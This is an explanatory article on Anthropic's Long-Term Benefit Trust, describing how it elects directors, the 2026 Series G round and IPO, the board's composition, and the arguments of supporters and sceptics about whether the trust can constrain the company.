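# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's governance after its $380 billion funding round

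## Who owns Anthropic and who chooses its board

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of models. It was founded in 2021, according to *Anthropic Raises $30B Series G at $380B Post-Money Valuation* (2026), a notice from Orrick, one of Anthropic's law firms. Two of its seven co-founders, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, are chief executive and president, respectively. Like most technology firms, Anthropic works for profit and has outside investors. Unusually, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the trust) elects and removes most of its directors through a special class of stock. The trust has up to five members, who own no part of Anthropic. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 with the stated aim of keeping the company to a public mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

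Investors put $30 billion into Anthropic in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. People disagree about what the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake, can do in a company of that size. The disagreement is hard to follow without some knowledge of corporate law.

### Boards, stock and trusts

A board of directors oversees a corporation. Directors leave most daily business to the managers, but they choose and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve the largest decisions. Stockholders own the corporation and control the directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own structure, explains that stockholders ordinarily elect directors, may remove them, and can sue them for failing in their fiduciary duties (duties of care and loyalty). Directors also often take part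 of their pay in stock, which gives them a personal reason to want the price to rise. Anthropic stressed that only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, so a member of the public who thinks a board is acting recklessly can do none of these.

A corporation's charter, the founding document it files with the state, can divide its stock into classes. Shares within a class all carry the same rights, but the charter can split votes and money very unevenly between classes. Anthropic has stock that carries votes but no claim on profits, and stock that carries a claim on profits but no votes. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to be paid before the founders and employees who hold common stock if the company is sold or shuts down.

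Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit written into its charter. In its account of the trust, Anthropic wrote that this legal structure gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh the public's interests. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before its listing, describes the balancing as a requirement. Both descriptions are fair, because Delaware's statute requires directors to balance these interests but doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

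The public benefit stated in Anthropic's charter has changed a little. The first charter, from 2021, promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, who used copies that a researcher had obtained from the state (Willison, 2026). The present charter refers to the long-term benefit of humanity instead. Anthropic's rival OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation (Ortutay, 2026). Under this legal form, stockholders still elect the directors, and Anthropic wanted the trust to fill that gap.

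Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can take them to court if they misuse it. The purpose of Anthropic's trust is the same as the company's. Its most important property is its Class T stock, which has no economic value but carries the right to elect and remove most of the directors. Anthropic called the result "a different kind of stockholder", which is about right, since the trust has an owner's right to vote without a financial stake.

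### The Series G round

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion in its Series G funding round, at a post-money valuation of $380 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The round had two lead investors and five co-leads. Anthropic also named 30 other significant investors and said that the round included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised.

| Kind of investor | Leads and co-leads | Others, a selection |
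| --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign and state-backed funds | GIC (Singapore), MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek (Singapore) |
| Hedge funds and trading firms | Coatue, D. E. Shaw Ventures | Appaloosa, D1 Capital Partners, Jane Street, Whale Rock |
| Venture and growth investors | Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ | Accel, Bessemer, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, Sequoia |
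| Asset managers, banks and private equity | none | BlackRock funds, Blackstone, Fidelity, Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase, TPG |
| Strategic partners | none | Microsoft, Nvidia |

GIC and Coatue led the round. Some investors don't fit neatly into one category. Coatue, for instance, runs hedge funds and also backs private companies, and The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* simply called it an investment firm. A strategic partner is an investor that also does business with the company. Microsoft offers Claude to its cloud customers, and Nvidia makes some of the chips Anthropic uses to train and run its models.

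The $30 billion round bought investors about 7.9% of Anthropic. The $380 billion valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the new cash, so investors valued the existing business at $350 billion. Anthropic's announcement did not include figures for individual investors. An even split among the 39 it named would have given each about 0.2%, though the lead investors presumably bought much more. Some investors also held older shares. GIC (2026) described its purchase as building on a significant investment in the previous round, the $13 billion Series F.

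The Series G round gave its investors very few votes. When Anthropic created the trust's stock, it also created one board seat for investors in Series C and later rounds to fill together. A Series G investor with voting shares therefore joined many others in choosing a single director. Large investors can ask for things other than votes, and whether Anthropic's have done so is a separate question.

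The other 92% or so belonged to founders, employees and earlier backers, including Amazon and Google. At the IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all of it in non-voting stock, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported from the final prospectus. Amazon also holds notes that would lift its share to 23.6% if it could convert all of them. Each co-founder has about 240 million shares, according to an earlier article, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That is a little under 2% each of the roughly 13.3 billion total shares implied by Amazon's holding. The 980 million shares in the public offering are about 7% of the same total, close to the stake that the Series G investors had bought nine months earlier for well under half the money.

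### The board in February 2026

The most careful public list of who elects Anthropic's directors comes from a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026) counts seven board seats under the charter then in force. Holders of common stock elected two, holders of voting preferred stock elected one, and the trust elected four. Together, this count and Anthropic's own announcements give the following picture of the board in February.

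| Director | Who elects the seat | Position in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | On the board |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Common stockholders | On the board |
| Yasmin Razavi, of the venture firm Spark Capital | Preferred stockholders | On the board |
| Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | The trust | On the board |
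| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | On the board |
| Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust | Joined on 13 February |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust | Not yet on the board; joined in April |

The trust had the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board before it had actually done so, and accounts of the company often confuse the two. Trust-elected directors were not a majority when the Series G closed. On 12 February the board had five members, two of them elected by the trust. Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment the next day, which brought the trust's directors to three of six. They became a majority, four of seven, when Narasimhan joined on 14 April, according to *Anthropic adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to its board* (Das, 2026). Anthropic's announcement of his appointment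 said that the trust's directors "now make up a majority of the Board".

Anthropic never said who had appointed Liddell, and loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. The April notice supports this inference. A majority of the seven seats is at least four, and with the Amodeis and Razavi in the stockholders' seats, the trust could have reached four only if it had chosen Liddell.

The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board well before it did so. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, examines the charter as it stood in 2024, when the board had five seats. It describes a schedule that let the trust fill two seats from July 2024 and three from November. The last step also had a funding trigger. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy quotes a clause that depends on the board finding that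 Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. On that schedule, about seventeen months passed between the trust gaining the right to choose a majority and having chosen one. Anthropic's largest funding round up to that point took place during those months.

Directors chosen by the trust held a majority only briefly, until Kreps stepped down in May 2026. In early October, loops still listed the seat as vacant. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three by the stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

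### What has happened to the $380 billion

The $380 billion valuation from February's Series G round is long out of date. It was roughly double the Series F valuation of $183 billion, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic closes $30 billion Series G at $380 billion valuation* (2026). Another private round raised the valuation to $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had sent regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents, and the public version followed on 26 October. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, about four times its Series G valuation. The total includes shares not yet issued that employees and noteholders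 may have a right to.

The listing also changed stockholders' voting power. A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds a single share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, while the trust keeps its right to elect most of the directors.

Observers have drawn three conclusions about this arrangement. Supporters think that directors chosen by disinterested trustees will give real weight to the public's interests. They include Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who served as outside counsel for Anthropic and wrote *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Sceptics suspect that the trust cannot or will not constrain the company, a worry raised in the LessWrong essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Critics on the investors' side object that the structure gives control to founders and trustees who need not answer to the people whose money is at risk. Anthropic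 itself warns in its filing that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote.

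## The case that the trust keeps the company to its mission

The people who built the trust set out the case for it in 2023, in Anthropic's announcement and in the article by its outside counsel Morley, Berger and Simmerman. Neither the company nor its lawyers are neutral. Their argument is a fairly ordinary piece of economics, though, and someone who distrusts Anthropic can still check it for weak points. In outline:

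1. Advanced AI may bring very large costs and benefits to people who have no contract with the company that builds it.
2. Under ordinary corporate law, directors answer only to stockholders.
3. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors weigh everyone else's interests, but gives nobody else the power to insist that they do.
4. A body with no financial stake should therefore choose most of the directors.

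### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists use the word externality for a cost or benefit that a transaction brings to someone who never agreed to it. Factory pollution is the textbook case. Anthropic also cited the danger that a failing bank poses to the rest of the financial system and the security risks that come from weapons makers. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for a better price or better terms if a company's conduct hurts them, but the general public has no contract with the company to renegotiate.

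Anthropic concluded from this that the greater a company's externalities, the less likely ordinary corporate governance is to serve people outside the company. It considered AI an extreme case, citing national security risks, economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity", as well as enormous possible benefits to health and safety. Governments usually handle externalities by law, such as with pollution limits or capital rules for banks. Anthropic said it changed its own governance because laws and social norms had not yet caught up with AI, and Morley and colleagues reported that the founders believed the same.

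That claim was stronger in 2023 than it is now. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two relevant laws. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that raised $30 billion in one round, so these laws have not made the claim obsolete.

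Stockholders' power over directors matters most when serving the public interest would mean giving up a lot of money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, and Gadinis thinks that rejecting the offer would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have considered the effect on the public.

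A PBC board might act lawfully in refusing such an offer, but the stockholders who missed out on the money could then elect new directors to accept the next one. Anthropic hoped the trust would close this gap in the legal form. If a trust elects a majority of the directors, disappointed stockholders can't replace the board, at least as long as the trust keeps its powers.

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers expected the company's mission to conflict often with stockholder returns. Morley and colleagues reported that the founders think safety and commercial success go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Anthropic likewise wrote that public benefit and stockholder returns do not conflict in most daily decisions. Revenue pays for the advanced models its safety researchers work on, and it makes Anthropic a serious enough competitor to start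 a "race to the top", its phrase for rivalry between AI companies over safety. Anthropic therefore did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

Anthropic wanted the trust for extreme events, and its main example was the temptation to release a powerful model before competitors do. Directors who answer to the trust could make sure managers had reason to test the model for catastrophic risks, or to secure it against theft by a foreign government, before releasing it, even if another company got to market sooner.

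This narrow brief makes the trust hard to judge from the outside. If the trustees mainly deal with rare emergencies, one would expect several quiet years whether the trust works well or does nothing.

### The design from 2023 to September 2026

Anthropic wrote a precursor to the trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its first large investment round, the Series A of 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic revised the legal structure with help from Morley and colleagues and from two advisers at Harvard Law School. When the Series C round closed in 2023, the company amended its charter and issued the Class T stock to the trust.

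The trust did not receive its full powers at once. The number of directors it could elect grew in steps:

| From | Seats the trust could fill | Seats on the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| July 2024 | 2 | 5 |
| November 2024 | 3 | 5 |
| February 2026 | 4 | 7 |

The last step planned in 2023 was to give the trust a third seat. Under the charter, this would happen on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. The trust gained the seat in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024. Fundraising thus brought the trust's majority forward by about two and a half years, and in this respect new investment strengthened the trust. The trust gained a fourth seat when the board expanded. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, it has had the right to elect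 four of seven directors since February 2026.

Anthropic said it went slowly so that it would have time to correct an untested structure before much depended on it. It also thought that a company works best with simple governance and few people to consult when it is young, and needs more checks as it matures because it affects more outsiders.

Anthropic states on the cover of its listing documents that the holder of the Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The trustees can't order the company to do anything or veto a product. If they dislike a decision, they can talk to the directors and, ultimately, replace the ones they elected.

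The trustees have to know what is coming to use that power in time, so the charter entitles them to advance notice of certain actions that could change the company or its business. AI Lab Watch found that one of these was a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes, which required five calendar days' notice. It would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but didn't know how much that would burden the company. The charter in force in early October 2026 also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable AI model, according to loops. Five days isn't long for part-time trustees to meet, take advice and replace a director, but it may be long enough to make a secret sale of the company impractical. AI Lab Watch, though generally sceptical of the trust, thought the charter's protections for the trust seemed good and consistent with a real attempt to give it some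 independence.

A separate agreement gives the trustees access to the company's information and resources. Morley and colleagues describe a broad power to request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The agreement probably matters more than public discussion suggests, because trustees who want to know whether managers have tested a model properly depend on what the company shows them, and the charter requires notice of only a few large events.

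### Who the trustees are and who picks them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the think tank RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the AI safety organization Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, with a narrow role that keeps the trust under Delaware law.

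Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, an arrangement that Morley and colleagues compare to the board of a non-profit hospital. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so that the others regularly reconsider whether that person should stay. Terms are renewable, and Zinner reports that there is no limit on renewals. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments and consider their views, but don't have to follow them. By the time of the listing, the trustees made appointments by majority vote after notifying a board committee.

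When Anthropic announced a new trustee in January 2026, it repeated that trustees have no financial stake in the company. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' article gives the trustees' pay. A fixed fee would tie trustees to the company much less than stock would, because it doesn't rise with the share price. It could still make a trustee reluctant to upset whoever decides whether to renew their term. The other trustees make that decision, which is one argument for letting trustees choose each other.

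Anthropic says the trustees both supervise and advise the company. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, it wrote that the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In the January notice, it said the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders. One body can do both. An adviser whom managers like and trust may learn more than a supervisor they avoid, but may also find it harder to remove a director over a disagreement.

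### Investors, pledges and the Public Benefit Fund

Supporters can argue that investors knew about the trust when they bought their shares. The Series A investors' documents included the planned committee, and the Series C investors bought in as Anthropic created the Class T stock. By the time of the Series G in February 2026, anyone could read the 2023 announcement, which said that the trust would elect a majority of the board. For buyers in the public offering, the cover of the filing described the trust. An investor who later complains that the directors gave up some profit for safety will have trouble claiming surprise.

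This is a decent argument about fairness but a weaker one that the trust constrains anyone. Investors who expected the trustees to hold back profitable models would presumably have wanted a lower price, yet the round valued the company at $380 billion. Perhaps investors agreed with the founders that safety is good for business, or perhaps they thought the trust would never interfere. The price fits both explanations. Investors may also have known that the trust existed without knowing its terms. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops wrote in October 2026, although large investors may well have seen it in private.

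The founders' pledges to donate also support this case. Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) puts the pledge at 80% of their wealth, which for them is probably about the same. Each founder held about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and would give away about $16 billion of that. The seven pledges total more than $110 billion.

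Supporters take the pledge as a sign that the founders are not in it for the money. It is some evidence of that, since people who want to get as rich as possible don't usually promise to give away four fifths of their wealth. The pledge does less to change the founders' incentives. A founder who keeps the promise still has about $4 billion in Anthropic stock, and the other $16 billion buys more for the founder's chosen causes when the share price is high, so even a generous founder may want the price to rise. The pledge also leaves the founders' control of the company intact, because the votes of the new Class F stock don't depend on how many other shares they own.

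The newest support is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a fund inside the company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), dated 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value grows above a set baseline. These 50% steps can be read in two ways. If each step is 50% above the last, a company worth three times the baseline has passed two of them (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), and the board could add 4%. If each step is half of the baseline, the company has passed four, and the board could add 8%.

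The fund received 846.8 million non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Those shares are about 5% of the company only if the total includes shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. Counted the same way, the founders' pledges come to about 8%. The Associated Press reported that all the commitments together would direct roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to the public good. That would leave about 7% for a programme in which employees pledge stock and the company matches it. About half the employees take part.

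Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to non-profits or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI. It ruled out spending any of the fund's stock on lobbying or political giving. It did not name anyone who would choose the recipients. Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its support.

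The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so Anthropic's board or people the board picks decide how to use the money, unless Anthropic has handed that decision to somebody else. Anthropic preferred this form to a tax-exempt charity because it allows several kinds of giving. It also leaves Anthropic with more control over the money, because US law ties a charity's assets to charitable purposes but places no such restriction on an ordinary company.

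The fund isn't independent evidence that Anthropic will keep to its mission, because the board decides whether to enlarge it and probably decides, directly or indirectly, how to spend it. The $70 billion is reassuring only to someone who already trusts the board and the trustees who elect most of it. The fund also has little to do with the problem the trust was meant to solve. Giving away part of the profits from AI may help people who lose their jobs to it, but it won't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

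### What outside raters have credited

Anthropic does well when independent groups compare AI companies' safety policies. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company applies as its models grow more capable, scored highest at 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's framework scored lowest at 8%.

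Anthropic's best-known governance score is 75%, on the criterion of having a dedicated executive risk officer. The median company scored zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail. But the score shouldn't be cited as an outside endorsement of the trust, because a risk officer works for the company and the trust is meant to have members who don't. Anthropic's overall score isn't a rating of the trust either.

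Such a score could show only whether a company had put commitments in writing, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documents may not reflect what companies actually do. They also finished their work before trust-elected directors held a majority of Anthropic's board. More broadly, they found that most companies lack independent oversight of safety decisions. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause in development, and leave unclear who has the final word. These findings support the trust's premise that someone other than the managers should be able to insist on such steps, but they don't show whether Anthropic's trustees can.

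### Where the argument could fail

The claim about externalities is probably the strongest part of the case. Someone who doubts that AI threatens humanity can still accept that it will affect a great many people who never dealt with Anthropic. The problems begin when the argument moves from this claim to the trust.

The trust gains the power to elect and remove most directors, but Anthropic described no change to stockholders' right to sue directors or to the practice of paying them in stock. A trust-elected director therefore still has duties that only stockholders can enforce, and may have a personal interest in the share price. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that a majority of the board would be accountable to the trust "as well as to stockholders".

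Having no stake in Anthropic removes a reason for the trustees to favour the share price, but the argument also requires them to have a reason to make difficult decisions. A trustee who wants to avoid conflict can accept the directors management suggests, even with no financial interest in doing so. Supporters would answer that Anthropic looked for trustees of strong character who understand AI's risks, and that the other trustees can decline to renew an idle one. Particular trustees may well have those qualities, but the safeguard then depends on who the trustees are, and Anthropic's board picked the first five.

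This reasoning has an odd gap, because the trustees are supposed to act for the public, yet the public has no more power to elect, remove or sue them than it has over ordinary directors. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Trustees of charities routinely act for people who have no say over them, and often do it well, but this doesn't give those people any control over the trustees.

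The trust can do its job in an emergency only if three of the argument's assumptions hold. The trustees have to choose directors who would accept a large loss for the sake of safety. Those directors have to be able to do so without losing in court. The trust also has to survive the dispute, although the failsafe provisions allow a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change it against the trustees' wishes. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

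Anthropic never claimed to have proved that the trust would pass such a test. In 2023 it called the design an experiment and a "considered hypothesis", and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to other companies. Morley and colleagues called it a "modest experiment". This modesty is to their credit, but neither the company nor its lawyers wrote down what result would count as a failure.

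## The case that the trust does not bind the company

Anthropic kept the agreement that governs the trustees private, so the public had to take much about the trust on faith. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, objected to this in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that everything Anthropic had published was consistent with a trust that stockholders could strip of its powers as soon as they disliked its decisions, though he didn't claim to know that the trust was a sham.

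Other sceptics think the wording of the agreement matters less than this suggests. They expect the company's need for so much money, and the intense competition it faces, to push any board towards profit, whoever elects it.

### Stein-Perlman's argument and his corrections

Stein-Perlman worked mostly from Anthropic's 2023 announcement and the article by its lawyers, Morley and colleagues. Neither gives the size of the supermajority that could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The size matters because a handful of big investors might reach 60% of the votes, while 95% would need nearly everyone to agree. Stein-Perlman also suspected that Amazon and Google held a large fraction of the shares, which would make a profit-minded supermajority easier to assemble.

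This power could have an effect even if stockholders never used it. Trustees who expect to lose their position over an unpopular decision may avoid making one, and to an outsider this would look like agreement with the managers. Stein-Perlman concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

"Powerless" was probably too strong a word even then, though the title qualified it with "maybe". Anthropic had said that changing the trust would take more than the simple majority of votes needed to replace an ordinary board. The trustees therefore had some formal protection, but nobody outside the company could tell how much.

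New facts soon refuted parts of the argument, and Stein-Perlman recorded several of them in comments under his own post. He stopped worrying about the unpublished milestones once he knew when the trust would gain its second and third board seats. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said that Amazon and Google, the two investors Stein-Perlman had named, held no voting shares and would not count towards any supermajority. Stein-Perlman still wanted to know who did hold the votes.

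Stein-Perlman then obtained the charter from Delaware. It protected the trust better than he had feared. Changing the trust's rights in the charter required the approval of three quarters of the board and a supermajority of stockholders, so trust-elected directors could block a change once they held most of the seats. He counted the lack of bad surprises as a small point in the trust's favour, and later came to think the stockholder threshold was reasonable. He still thought the most important terms were probably in the trust agreement.

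loops reached the same place by another route in October 2026. The charter then in force had no provision for other stockholders to override the trust, and even converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares took the trust's consent. If stockholders had a way to dismantle the trust, loops reasoned, it had to be in the trust agreement. The charter had narrowed the argument to a single document without settling it.

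Stein-Perlman had also worried that the clause letting the company and some stockholders enforce the trust agreement might let investors give the trustees orders. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. He welcomed this but had not checked it, and remained somewhat suspicious.

The law of purpose trusts supports the reassuring reading. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its creator must appoint someone else to enforce it, and a court will appoint someone if the creator doesn't. Anthropic therefore had to give somebody the right to enforce its trust.

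Stockholders are still an odd choice to enforce the trust, as the same chapter points out. They may sue disloyal trustees who harm the company, but they have little reason to sue lax trustees who let it release something unsafe and profitable. So even if the clause is ordinary, it can leave nobody with a motive to enforce the trust on the public's behalf. This is a better objection than Stein-Perlman's original one, and the reply about Delaware practice doesn't answer it.

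### The dispute over secrecy

Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least the stockholder percentages needed to change it. He also asked the company to say whether the trust had elected any directors, and to promise to announce future changes. If Anthropic couldn't publish the agreement, he suggested letting an auditor read it and report an overall impression. He didn't ask for a stronger trust, and he accepted that some other group might reasonably have power over the trustees.

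He argued that Anthropic had little reason to withhold a few percentages unless the terms were weak enough to embarrass it. The company's silence is some evidence of weak terms, but not much. Strong terms could be awkward too, since a customer or prospective investor might not like to read how a few outsiders could replace most of the board. Companies also keep contracts private out of habit. The largest investors had probably seen the terms, though, so the fear of alarming them can't explain much of the silence.

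Anthropic did become more open in 2024. It listed its directors and trustees on a main page of its website and acknowledged that two of the five original trustees had left. Jason Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of his employer, RAND. Paul Christiano had left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Stein-Perlman welcomed the page but was disappointed that he had not heard about Matheny's departure sooner.

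More than two years later, shortly before the listing, loops found three agreements still private:

| Private agreement | What it might contain |
| --- | --- |
| Trust agreement | A way for stockholders to dissolve the trust, and further rules for choosing trustees |
| Voting agreement | An obligation on the trust to elect directors in certain ways |
| Investors' rights agreement | Special powers for the director whom the preferred stockholders elect |

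The voting agreement had received much less attention than the trust agreement, but could matter just as much. A trust that had promised its votes in advance would have little real choice, even if nobody could dissolve it. loops had no evidence of such a promise, since the charter implied only that the trust was a party to the voting agreement. loops called for Anthropic to publish both documents, and thought the company might do so as part of the listing.

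The Wall Street Journal made the same complaint to a much larger audience on 22 October. Its reporter Theo Francis, in a German version published by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque and subject to rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. Yet he also wrote that the trust had enormous influence and the authority to block important decisions. Stein-Perlman had looked at a similar gap in the record and worried that the trustees might have no real power, and too little was public to rule out either reading.

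Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later. The prospectus cover supports a more modest account than the newspaper's. The trustees can't block a decision themselves, but the directors they elect can.

The filing also changed the answer to Stein-Perlman's main question. In June, Fortune (2026) had covered a paper that said a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. After reading the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them, one of the ten main findings he listed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Sceptics in 2024 had mostly worried about outside investors. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees could also be overruled by the people whose work they are supposed to check.

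The most striking disclosures in the 33 exhibits Anthropic attached to the prospectus were commercial. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. The Google term bears on the other half of the sceptics' case, because the company's funding can depend on sales even if its board wants to slow down.

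### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the phrase "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company at a premium, planning to make it more profitable by making it less responsible. Small stockholders may dislike the plan, but they take the money because no single small holding will decide the outcome, so none of them feels responsible for it. Directors who foresee such a bid cut the costly commitments themselves. Many directors also believe they have a duty to maximise the value of the shares, so the drift can happen without any bidder.

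Anthropic's structure defends fairly well against this version of the problem. A bidder who bought every publicly traded share would still hold less than half of the general vote and could not elect the trust's directors. Hart and Zingales themselves suggest resisting drift through shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter written when Anthropic was still private, argues that AI companies have defended themselves against the wrong people. Ordinary employees and suppliers don't much like risk, because a failed company stops paying them. But AI companies give shares to staff and to the technology firms that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, gain enormously if the company grows, and they can also cripple it by leaving or cutting off supplies, which an ordinary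 stockholder can't do.

Staff and cloud companies can put pressure on the directors no matter who elects them. Suppose the trustees choose a majority who want to delay a profitable model for six months. The delay lowers the value of the staff's shares, and a researcher who objects can find another well-paid job within days. A cloud company that had counted on the sales may become less willing to provide the next round of money or chips. Even though the directors have broken no rule and nobody has voted against them, they now have to weigh safety against losing the people and machines they need. OpenAI's board faced this kind of pressure in 2023, when it dismissed its chief executive and took him back within days.

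Anthropic's finances give this argument some support but also partly answer it. Mowshowitz found that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. With that much cash, it could survive a delay of some months. But it had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Anthropic would need nearly twelve years of sales to cover those purchases, so it has in effect promised its suppliers that it will keep growing fast.

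Competition has the same effect. Mowshowitz thinks that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone and would want any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A director chosen purely for concern about safety might well agree. If the founders are right that a company has to be at the front to influence how others behave, falling behind would seem to hurt safety too, which gives the director a safety reason to do what the stockholders already wanted.

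The weak point of this argument is its assumption about what the staff want. People who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI could use the same leverage to stop a reckless release, and about half of them have pledged stock to good causes. If managers lost interest in safety, the employees might be the trust's strongest allies. Nobody knows which side they would take, given that their shares have made many of them rich. The chapter also describes its account of how staff and Microsoft overpowered OpenAI's board as partly speculative, and it leaves open whether Anthropic will hold to its mission.

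One remedy in the chapter, which would expand the trust's role, is for companies to pay staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. An outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the most likely to judge fairly whether the goals had been met. But such awards usually run for about three years, and the harm from a piece of research might not appear until long after the researcher has sold the shares.

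### What corporate governance can't do

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School had reached a related conclusion soon after the crisis at OpenAI. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) drew five lessons from the crisis and, in the words of its abstract, "one dire warning". The first lesson is that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both investors and executives, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). The second is that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Tallarita allowed that somebody might one day design a structure that fully contains it, but didn't think anyone had yet.

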